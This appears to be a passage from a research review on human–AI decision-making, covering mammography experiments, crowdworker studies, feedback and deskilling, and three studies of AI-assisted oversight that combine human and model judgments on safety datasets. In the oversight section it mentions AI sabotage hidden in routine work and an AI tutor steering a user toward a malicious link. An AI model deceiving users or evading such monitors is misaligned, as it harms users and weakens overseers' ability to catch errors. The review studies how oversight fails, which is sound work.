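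The order of the cases probably also matters. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first mistake. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an algorithm's later advice. Two studies that use the same mammograms in different orders could therefore get different values of t0.

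The kind of mistake an AI makes also affects how much people trust it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which people thought an AI was less accurate if it had failed on an easy task than if it had failed on a hard one. If researchers select difficult cases to leave room for improvement, participants will mostly see mistakes that look excusable. They may then trust the AI more than people who see it fail on easy tasks at work.

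### The laboratory effect

Experiments can understate how well people perform at work, even though participants have a quiet room and no queue. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), David Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had originally read for real patients, along with a common set that none of them had seen. The researchers compared these decisions with the original clinical ones. The radiologists did significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (P < 0.01).

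The experiment therefore understated how well the radiologists perform in the clinic. If a study of AI assistance understates the unaided group's performance in the same way, it will overstate how much the AI helps, unless it understates the assisted group's performance just as much.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, criticise this result because computer-aided detection was available for the clinical readings but not in the laboratory. Their own study kept the equipment, the response options and the available information the same. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each reread about 200 mammograms that they had reported in the previous five years. The researchers measured agreement between the two readings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.72 when the experts reread the images in their own clinics and 0.73 in a laboratory, but 0.69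 without the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison. A separate group of experts who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency.

This time the readers tended to score higher in the test than in the clinic, and the difference was significant for three of the ten. But Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could have produced much of that rise. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers that its reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes the clinical detection rate at 50%. If luck played any part in the misses, the reader would probably catch some of them on a second look. Five other experts who read one of these sets caught 70% of its cancers. They were also working under test conditions, so their result doesn't separate the effect of case selection from the effect of being tested,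 but it shows that 50% is an unusually low starting point.

Where radiologists read a test set seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* found no significant difference in overall performance between 325 test-set readings at workshops and 237 at radiologists' own clinics. Soh and colleagues' agreement figures were also almost identical in the two places. Other differences between tests and real work are more likely causes. Cancers are far more common in a test, and the reader's answers don't affect whether a woman is called back. Australian standards also advise clinics to recall no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones, but a reader taking a test can recall as many as they like.

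These results conflict less than they appear to. The readers that Evans and colleagues tested found more cancers in the laboratory and probably raised more false alarms, so whether they did better there depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A laboratory can make readers more willing to report cancer without changing their skill. That can't explain everything, because Soh and colleagues saw little change in false alarms. None of these studies measured the benefit of AI in both settings, so they show that readers' performance without AI can change a lot between settings, but not how much the benefit of AI changes with it.

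Behaviour can also drift during a single session. In *Retrospective review of the drop in observer detection performance over time*, Taylor-Phillips reanalysed several experiments with enriched sets and found that readers took 9–23% less time per case as the session went on. In sessions of 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, readers found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms by the end. Shorter mammogram sessions, with 27 or 50 cases, showed no such change. If everyone in an experiment worked alone first and with AI second, the measured effect of the AI would include this drift.

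### Crowdworkers, professionals and incentives

Researchers often recruit members of the public because professionals are expensive and hard to find. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people recruited through the online platform Prolific received erroneous support from an AI while judging whether defendants were guilty. A system that Spanish prisons use inspired the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that officials in that field would have been a more suitable sample.

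On average, crowdworkers seem to gain less from AI than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues found a significant difference (p < 0.001) in their 2026 meta-analysis, but they treat such comparisons as exploratory because experiments with crowdworkers also tend to differ in other ways, such as the task. If the difference is real, the many experiments on crowdworkers understate how much other people gain from AI.

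Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, since everyone does the same task. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports how seeing an AI's output changed people's accuracy in reading X-rays. Correct output raised accuracy by 13.0 points among radiography students and by 13.4 among all participants, including the students. Wrong output lowered it by 9.6 points among the students but by only 4.8 among all participants. Experience apparently made little difference to how much correct output helped, but it somewhat reduced the harm from wrong output.

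How much that protection matters depends on how many of the cases the AI gets right. If it is right on half of them, these figures imply an average gain of 1.7 points for the students and 4.3 for the whole group. If it is right on 90%, the gains are 10.7 and 11.6. Students therefore stand in fairly well for professionals when the AI is accurate, but poorly when researchers have filled the set with AI errors.

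Other studies give less reason to expect expertise to help people use AI well. In *AISIM*, when an AI tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, clinicians who used the tool had about 3.8 times the odds of matching its suggestions as clinicians who didn't. The researchers found no significant difference between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and specialists, but the estimates for each group are too imprecise to rule out a difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, a team's own skill did not predict how well it used the AI. One strong team ignored too much good advice, one weak team accepted too much bad advice, and teams of middling skill had the best balance.

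Incentives differ too. A student who earns course credit for taking part loses nothing by missing a cancer in a test image. The student's score may also count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, while a radiologist has to consider how bad each would be for the patient. Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more independent of the AI. A professional who overrules it and is wrong may have to explain why, and the hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to skip some of the investigations the algorithm called for.

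Experiments also tend to show people the AI's advice whether or not they want it. When Kunar let 20 students choose whether to see a program's marks on mammograms, the students asked for the marks on only 34% of trials. A tool that staff can ignore may have much less effect at work than in a study that always shows its output.

### How a trial changes the decisions it measures

A randomised experiment in a real workplace avoids artificial cases and substitute participants, but its design can still affect how people use the AI. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release people before trial. The judge saw an algorithm's risk score only for even-numbered cases. The standard analysis compares the even- and odd-numbered cases, on the assumption that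 seeing a score in one case doesn't affect the decision in any other.

That assumption may be wrong, because the judge is the same person throughout. Someone who wants to treat all defendants alike, but has a score for only half of them, might decide to ignore the scores. Raji and Liu define responsiveness, J, as the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that differs from their own view. They model three ways in which the judge's earlier cases could change it:

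| Model | What changes J | What the experimenter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | J rises as the judge sees scores in a larger share of cases | How many cases get a score |
| Capacity constraint | J falls as the judge sees more "high risk" predictions | The cut-off for "high risk" |
| Low trust | J falls as the judge sees more of the algorithm's mistakes | Which algorithm to use |

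In a simple version of the exposure model, the judge ignores the scores until they have appeared in more than a certain share of cases, and follows them from then on. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows scores in half the cases will find no effect. But showing them in every case would change every decision on which the judge and the algorithm disagree.

The low-trust model describes the reverse of complacency, with people deferring to the AI less when it errs more. A hypothetical example shows how this affects reweighting. Suppose that people choosing between two options are right 70% of the time on their own, whether or not the AI is right, and that they defer to it with probability J, which equals 0.9 minus the AI's error rate. When the AI is right, they succeed if they were already right or if they defer, so their success rate is t1 = 0.7 + 0.3 × J. When it is wrong, they succeed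 only if they were already right and don't defer, so their success rate is t0 = 0.7 × (1 − J).

| | Experiment (AI wrong on 30%) | Work (AI wrong on 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness, J | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right, t1 | 88% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong, t0 | 28% | 10.5% |
| Team accuracy | 70% | about 91% |

Reweighting the experiment's t1 and t0 to the real case mix would give a predicted team accuracy of 85%. The true figure is about six points higher because people accept more of the AI's correct answers, but they also catch only 10.5% of its mistakes instead of 28%. An organisation that wants accurate decisions would therefore get better results than predicted, while one that employs people specifically to catch the AI's errors would have a much weaker safeguard than it would expect from the experiment.

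These are models of how people might behave, and the evidence from Dane County is inconclusive. Wang and Baiocchi report that the researchers who analysed the trial found no sign that scores in some cases affected decisions in others, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect such an effect.

### Practice and feedback

Most participants in these experiments are new to both the task and the AI. Jain and colleagues had a rare chance to see how raters perform with more practice, because they ran their fact-checking experiments in several waves with the same pool of raters. People working alone were right on 75.1% of the sentences in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, after the pool had had more practice.

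This changed how much the AI helped. In the second wave, raters did better on the low-confidence cases if the AI showed them search results and quotations from web pages but no verdict. In the third, this evidence-only help made no significant difference (p = 0.647). The most leading form of help, which added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate than they were when working alone (p = 0.004). The estimated loss is 0.317 on the log-odds scale, which would lower a 75% chance of a right answer to about 69%.

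One plausible reason is that people had improved while the AI's verdicts had not. People had been more accurate than the AI on these cases from the start, so practised raters had little to gain by following it. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that the form of assistance has to change as people's skill does. Hybridisation, which divided the cases between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence, still beat both people and the AI alone in the third wave. This suggests that dividing the cases gave a more lasting benefit than the assistance did.

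The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign some raters to practise, and weaker raters may have dropped out between waves. Either explanation has similar consequences for someone planning to use such a tool, since experienced staff will also partly be people who were good enough to stay.

Practice might instead help people use the AI better, particularly if they find out which of its answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that experiments underestimate collaboration because they give people little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only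 ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

The table gives their estimates for complementarity in Hedges' g, with 95% credible intervals:

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explains its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Studies that gave people explanations without feedback had clearly negative results. With feedback, the estimate is positive, but the interval includes zero and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people check whether an AI that gives good explanations is also right. That would fit the results of Bansal and colleagues, whose participants tended to follow answers more often if they came with explanations, even when the answers were wrong.

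None of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked a dozen such differences one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. In three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to align with the better-performing AI when they had informative signals, but not otherwise.

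The typical experiment may therefore be too pessimistic for some jobs but not others. A shop manager who orders stock with an AI's help finds out within days whether the forecast was right. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn about a missed cancer for years, and a content moderator may never learn that a review was fake. For jobs like the last two, an experiment that reveals the right answer after every case would probably overstate what people can achieve with AI. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Feedback can also mislead people, as in the face-matching experiment, where a run of correct predictions led them to trust the AI too much.

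### Repeated exposure and loss of skill

Someone who has worked with an AI for a year may use it differently from a newcomer, and may also be better or worse at working without it. In a review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that behaviour changes over time. They define four effects that a trial could measure at a given moment. A hypothetical worker's accuracy shows how the four fit together:

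| Worker's past | Today | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | Works alone | 70% |
| Never had the AI | Uses it for the first time | 76% |
| Always had the AI | Uses it | 73% |
| Always had the AI | Works alone | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between a regular user and a first-time user, here −3 points. Adding the two gives the global effect of 3 points, which compares a workplace that has always had the AI with one that never had it. The skilling effect compares a regular user who loses the AI with someone who never had it. Here it is −4 points, so the worker has lost skill.

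A short experiment measures something close to the immediate effect, while an organisation that adopts the tool permanently gets the global effect. In this example, the benefit measured in the experiment would be twice the lasting benefit. Habituation can also be positive, if people learn when to trust the AI, and the immediate effect can then be lower than the global one. The skilling effect matters when the system fails or when staff also handle cases that the AI doesn't cover.

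To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop using it at different times. Randomising case by case, as in Dane County, gives biased estimates if people become more complacent, tire of false alerts or gradually learn when the algorithm is right. Everyone in such a trial has the AI for only some cases, so nobody resembles either a regular user or a person who has never seen it.

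An AI's mistakes can influence people's habits as well as their individual decisions. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected their data during an outbreak. With the balanced version, people came to rely on the AI more appropriately over time. The unbalanced version disrupted this learning and reinforced people's tendency to ignore how common each disease is.

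*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a longer-lasting influence. Participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark. In the first phase, people who used the AI without a warning about its errors misclassified 35% of these samples, while people who worked without the AI misclassified 4%. In the second phase, the same groups misclassified 24% and 6%. The study treats this as a bias that people acquire from the AI. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes barely lowered their error rate in the first phase, to 32%, but lowered it to 15% in the second.

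## Three studies of AI-assisted oversight on successively broader data

Developers need people to check what AI systems write and do, both to train the systems and to catch errors or harmful behaviour in use. Checking gets harder as the output becomes longer and more specialised. An AI can help, but it also makes mistakes, so researchers have tested whether people and an AI judge output better together than either does alone.

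Three of these studies form a sequence in which closely related teams looked for a promising early result in more varied data. Jain and colleagues used a single fact-checking task in 2025. In May 2026, Xu and colleagues reported results on items from nine sources, and in October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported results on eight datasets related to AI safety. Rishub Jain was joint first author of the 2025 paper and led both later projects, which extended its methods.

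### How hybridisation works

In confidence-based hybridisation, people and the AI answer separately, and a rule then picks one of the two answers for each case. The fact-checking study did this in four steps:

1. The AI judges each case many times. Its most common verdict becomes its answer, and the share of attempts that agree with that verdict becomes its confidence.
2. Several people judge the same case without seeing the AI's verdict, and the majority vote becomes the human answer.
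3. The researchers choose a confidence threshold, T.
4. If the AI's confidence is above T, the hybrid uses the AI's answer. Otherwise it uses the human answer.

In practice, people would only have to judge the cases at or below the threshold, but researchers running an experiment collect human answers to all the cases so they can compare thresholds.

Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. Shi and colleagues define opportunity (Ω) as the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, and risk (R) as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. They use the term "oracle" for a rule that picks a right answer whenever there is one. No real system has such a rule, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any method of choosing between the two answers.

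Let B be the share of cases on which both are right. Then:

human accuracy = B + Ω

AI accuracy = B + R

oracle accuracy = B + Ω + R

The oracle is more accurate than the AI by Ω and more accurate than people by R. The largest possible gain over the more accurate of the two is therefore the smaller margin, min(Ω, R).

Of the 3,957 items in Shi's set, people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 49.8% right, only people got 12.7% right, and only Sonnet got 15.5% right. People therefore scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. The oracle, which is right whenever either of them is, scored 78.0%, or 12.7 points above Sonnet.

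### A gain on one fact-checking task

Jain and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web and judge whether a sentence from a chatbot was accurate. Alone, it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 80.6%. With the threshold at 0.62, the hybrid scored 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

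People judged only 280 sentences in this hybrid, and on those they were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This is a large advantage, but it applies to less than 15% of the set:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

The hybrid got about 30 more sentences right out of 1,918. The overall gain would be diluted in the same way in real use, by an amount that depends on the mix of cases. If the AI were unsure about only 5% of sentences and people kept their 10.8-point advantage on them, the overall gain would be about half a point.

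The 1.6-point gain is probably slightly overstated because the researchers chose the threshold on these same sentences, and the p-value doesn't account for that choice. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Results on broader data

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on 634 items and testing them on another 952. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, they tried several rules, including one that used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was low and people's was high. The AI alone scored 68.9%, people 49.9%, and the best hybrid 69.3%. The best hybrid gained 0.4 points over the AI alone, or four items. The oracle would have gained 8.9 points, because on 85 items only people were right.

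They estimated their statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference this small, at 5.4%. By that estimate, the study could hardly distinguish a 0.4-point gain from zero, since a test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. But 5.4% is roughly what a standard formula gives for two separate samples of items. The hybrid and the AI answered the same items and agreed on nearly all of them, so a paired comparison is more precise. The hybrid used nine of the 85 human answers that would have corrected the AI, so a net gain of four implies that it also replaced about five right answers with wrong ones. Those counts give a rough 95% interval for the gain of −0.3 to 1.2 points. Hybridisation may not have helped at all on this set, and it probably helped less than the 1.6 points in the fact-checking study.

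Shi and colleagues' result looks worse at first. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting it, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. Even after they picked the rule that did best on each configuration's test items, the hybrids averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

That average isn't comparable with the gains in the earlier studies, because it compares each hybrid with whichever source did better on that dataset and includes poor measures of confidence. A simple rule that chose the more self-consistent of Sonnet and unassisted people scored 67.9% on all 3,163 test items combined. This was 0.9 points above Sonnet alone, and the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero.

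| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Items scored | 1,918 | 952 | 3,163 |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| Hybrid with unassisted people | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Oracle | Not reported | 77.8% | 79.1% |

The 0.9-point gain depends on the mix of datasets. CulturalBench, a set of questions about cultural knowledge, supplied 39% of the test items, and the hybrid beat both sources on it. If all eight datasets count equally and the hybrid is compared with the better source on each, it scores more than half a point lower. On SafeAgentBench, a test of whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, the hybrid scored 79.3%, one point better than Sonnet but more than five points worse than people alone.

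Hybridisation did better on tasks that involve looking up facts. Xu and colleagues included FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that people can answer by searching the web. The hybrid got three more of its 180 test questions right than the AI alone, out of a total gain of four across the study. On questions from the same source, Shi and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points with Sonnet but only 0.4 with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which already scored 89.2% alone. The original finding may therefore hold for similar tasks, although answering a question differs somewhat from checking a sentence, and the size of the gain depends on the model.

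### Why the hybrids missed most of the opportunity

In the two later studies, the hybrids in the table achieved only about 5% and 7% of the gain the oracle would have achieved. In fact-checking, low confidence was a good guide to when to rely on people, because they did much better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. People had no such advantage on the 122 low-confidence test items in Xu's set, where they scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%.

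The AI's average confidence helps explain this. Adjusted to match its actual accuracy, the AI's confidence averaged 0.65 on items that only people got right and 0.52 on items that neither got right. As the threshold rises from zero, the first items sent to people are therefore mostly ones they also get wrong. Even a threshold tuned on the test items would have gained at most 0.6 points.

The AI can also be confidently wrong. In 39 cases on SafeAgentBench's unsafe tasks, people correctly refused but Sonnet accepted in all five attempts. The rule kept Sonnet's answer because it resolved ties in confidence in favour of the AI. Two of Shi and colleagues' routing methods both missed about 59% of the available human corrections on the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, which most resemble the work of catching harmful behaviour, but only 3–4% on the other five.

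Adjusting the AI's confidence to match its accuracy doesn't solve this. An AI that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to replace. A useful confidence measure has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. AUC, used earlier for mammography, can also measure how well confidence separates the two, with 0.5 meaning chance. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73. On the deception transcripts in Xu's set, every measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUC close to 0.5.

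Some of the opportunity also comes from lucky guesses. The largest opportunity in that set was 21.9%, on the SHADE-Arena transcripts, where the AI was wrong 42.2% of the time. Someone who answered these yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right on about half of the AI's errors, an opportunity of 21.1%. People were right on only 42.2% of the transcripts overall, so there is little reason to think a better rule could have made much use of their answers. An opportunity is more convincing when people do better than chance on the AI's errors, as they did on unsafe robot tasks.

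Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between people and the AI by the content of the question instead of by confidence, which was the closest thing to a direct test of transfer in the three studies. Xu and colleagues had found that people tended to do better on simple web look-ups and at spotting social manipulation, while the AI did better on chains of reasoning and on sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each new question and either answered it or left it to people.

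The patterns did not carry over well. Averaged over the eight datasets, this method scored 1.1 points below GPT-5.4-mini alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.496). It gained 4.6 points on one deception dataset and lost 6.9 on CulturalBench. It gave 98% of the FACTS Search questions to people, who did no better on them than the AI. The pattern for look-ups had come from just 12 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong and people got right, and a newer model may no longer fail on questions like those. The model and the tasks both changed, so the test can't show which was responsible.

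### Assistance and human corrections

A hybrid can also use answers from people who have had help from the AI. Jain and colleagues got their best result this way. They compared nine forms of help on the low-confidence sentences, and the most successful was the evidence-only help described earlier, which gives search results and quotations but no verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, to between 84% and 86%, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

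With evidence-assisted raters, the hybrid reached 91.3%, two points more than with unassisted ones. This probably overstates the effect of the evidence, because the assisted answers came from a later wave that was open to raters who had already practised the task. When separate groups worked with and without the evidence in the same wave, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Because those sentences are only part of the whole set, the gain amounts to about 0.9 points overall. The benefit may also depend on motivation, since the difference was smaller (72.4% against 68.9%) and not significant among raters who could earn a bonus for accuracy.

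Neither of the later studies tested evidence without a verdict, the method behind the 91.3% result, so it is unknown whether that method works on broader data.

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

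The researchers also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and ask people for help with those it was unsure about. This helped with some factual questions but failed on all 17 low-confidence deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the case into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

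Shi and colleagues adapted both methods. In one, they showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, and in the other, they used Gemini to split the task.

| | Three answers from Sonnet | Task split by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy, without / with help | 62.5% / 61.7% | 62.5% / 64.5% |
| Change when the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without / with help | 36.7% / 20.6% | 36.2% / 21.8% |
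| Opportunity, without / with help | 12.7% / about 7.1% | 13.2% / about 8.0% |

Splitting the task modestly improved overall accuracy, but people with this help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, so their answers were less useful to a hybrid. Both kinds of help were also a poor fit for an overseer whose job is to stop dangerous actions. On detailed unsafe plans for the household robot, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the split task, while it rose on safe plans.

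The size of these losses is uncertain. The team's records don't establish that raters were assigned to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also had no web search, although the models did when they answered two of the datasets alone. The lack of search probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on FACTS Search when people saw the three answers. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because individual raters still lost 11 to 13 points on AI errors when all eight datasets counted equally.

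Xu's study showed no similar loss, but this isn't much of a contradiction. Its low-confidence items were so hard that unaided individuals were right on only 19.3% of those the AI got wrong, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Comparing the three results

Across all test items, combining the AI with unassisted people improved on the AI alone by 1.6, 0.4 and 0.9 points in the three studies. These gains don't decline steadily as the data get broader, but the studies also differed in their models, raters, rules and forms of assistance. The AI led people by 7 points in the first study, 19 in the second and about 2 in the third. No team applied an earlier study's model, raters and threshold unchanged to new data, so the sequence can't isolate how well the results transfer.

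The two later sets are broader but also curated, so they are not necessarily more representative. Testing a method on a set drawn from eight sources can still show that it fails on some kinds of task.

The raters limit the comparison too. All three teams recruited them through Prolific, and none required expertise in the subject of each question. Xu and colleagues let them consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some "unassisted" answers may have repeated an AI's mistakes. That would make the measured opportunity smaller than it would be for people working without AI.

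The studies do support the narrower conclusion that a hybrid can gain little even when people are right on many cases the AI gets wrong, because its rule must also identify those cases. Human answers still complemented Sonnet's better than Gemini's did, although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. On Shi's test items, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

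### Stronger models

All the models in these studies were much weaker than the strongest available by late 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview are smaller models built for speed and low cost. Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate overall in the October study, but stronger models were available by then.

The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate. Unassisted people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. If a stronger model scored 90% on the same items and unassisted people were right on the same share of its errors, the opportunity would fall from 12.7% to 3.7%. A hybrid that achieved 7% of that possible gain, as the Sonnet hybrid did, would improve on the AI by less than 0.3 percentage points.

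Other changes could offset this. A stronger model may better recognise when it is likely to be wrong, so a hybrid could find more of the remaining corrections. The model may also gather better evidence for people to check. But the systems under oversight are also improving, and their mistakes may become harder for both people and the AI to notice.

The 2024 meta-analysis can't establish which of these effects will be larger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly used classifiers and predate frontier language models, so their effect sizes may not apply to current systems.

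Changing the model also makes an old threshold unreliable. The 0.62 in the fact-checking study was a level of agreement among one model's repeated answers, and another model with the same level of agreement may have a very different chance of being right.

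## Medical AI tested in experiments and then in clinics

Medicine has the longest record of tools that researchers first tested on prepared cases and later studied on patients. These studies report two kinds of results, diagnostic accuracy and patient outcomes. Accuracy includes sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who are correctly identified, and specificity, the share of people without it who are correctly cleared. Outcomes are what happens to patients afterwards, such as whether they recover. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because some of the extra disease a tool finds would never have caused harm, and doctors could have treated some of it just as well later.

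### Older detection software for mammograms

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998. The software marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides whether any need follow-up. According to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, the early evidence for the software came from laboratory studies of how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. Those studies could not show whether radiologists would act on the right marks and dismiss the wrong ones. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

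In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD software. Of these cases, 31 were interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a mammogram that radiologists judged normal. With the software, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2% without it. But they also recalled 23.9% of the 89 women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

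Based on these figures, the radiologists' d′, which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, was about 0.5 both with and without the software. The software apparently made them more willing to recall women but no better at telling which women had cancer.

In the experiment, the software led to about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. That sounds like a good trade, but a quarter of the women in the set had cancer. In a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would give

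extra cancers found: 5 × 0.098 ≈ 0.5 per 1,000 women

extra false recalls: 995 × 0.070 ≈ 70 per 1,000 women

or about 140 false recalls for each additional cancer.

Results from routine use were similar. In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton published a study of 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers after adoption, that could easily be chance. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to about 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer detected. The study set off a "firestorm of debate", according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*.

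The closeness of 140 and 157 is partly luck, because every cancer in the 2003 set was one that radiologists had already missed, which gave the software an unusually good chance to help. Even so, the experiment's reweighted result, though it looked unimpressive, was a better guide to practice than the share of cancers the software could mark.

Lehman and colleagues had much more data, from 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The result stayed the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain it.

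Their explanation is mainly about false marks. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would help radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on the same women's mammograms. A radiologist would have to take the one useful mark seriously after dismissing thousands of others. The software can also do harm by marking nothing, as in the experiments by Kunar and colleagues. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

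None of these comparisons in routine use was randomised, and facilities that buy new software may differ from those that don't. The harm that Fenton's team found also looks smaller in later data. In an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms summarised by NEJM Clinician, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. But confounding would have to be quite strong to hide a large benefit in studies of this size.

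Some of the disagreement is about what the software should replace. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. AuntMinnie reports a similar argument from the radiologist Gromet, whose group found higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet pointed out that most US practices can't afford two readers. A tool can reasonably replace a second radiologist in one country and add very little to a single radiologist in another.

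### AI in Swedish breast screening

Current mammography AI has done much better in practice. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

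*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
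| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

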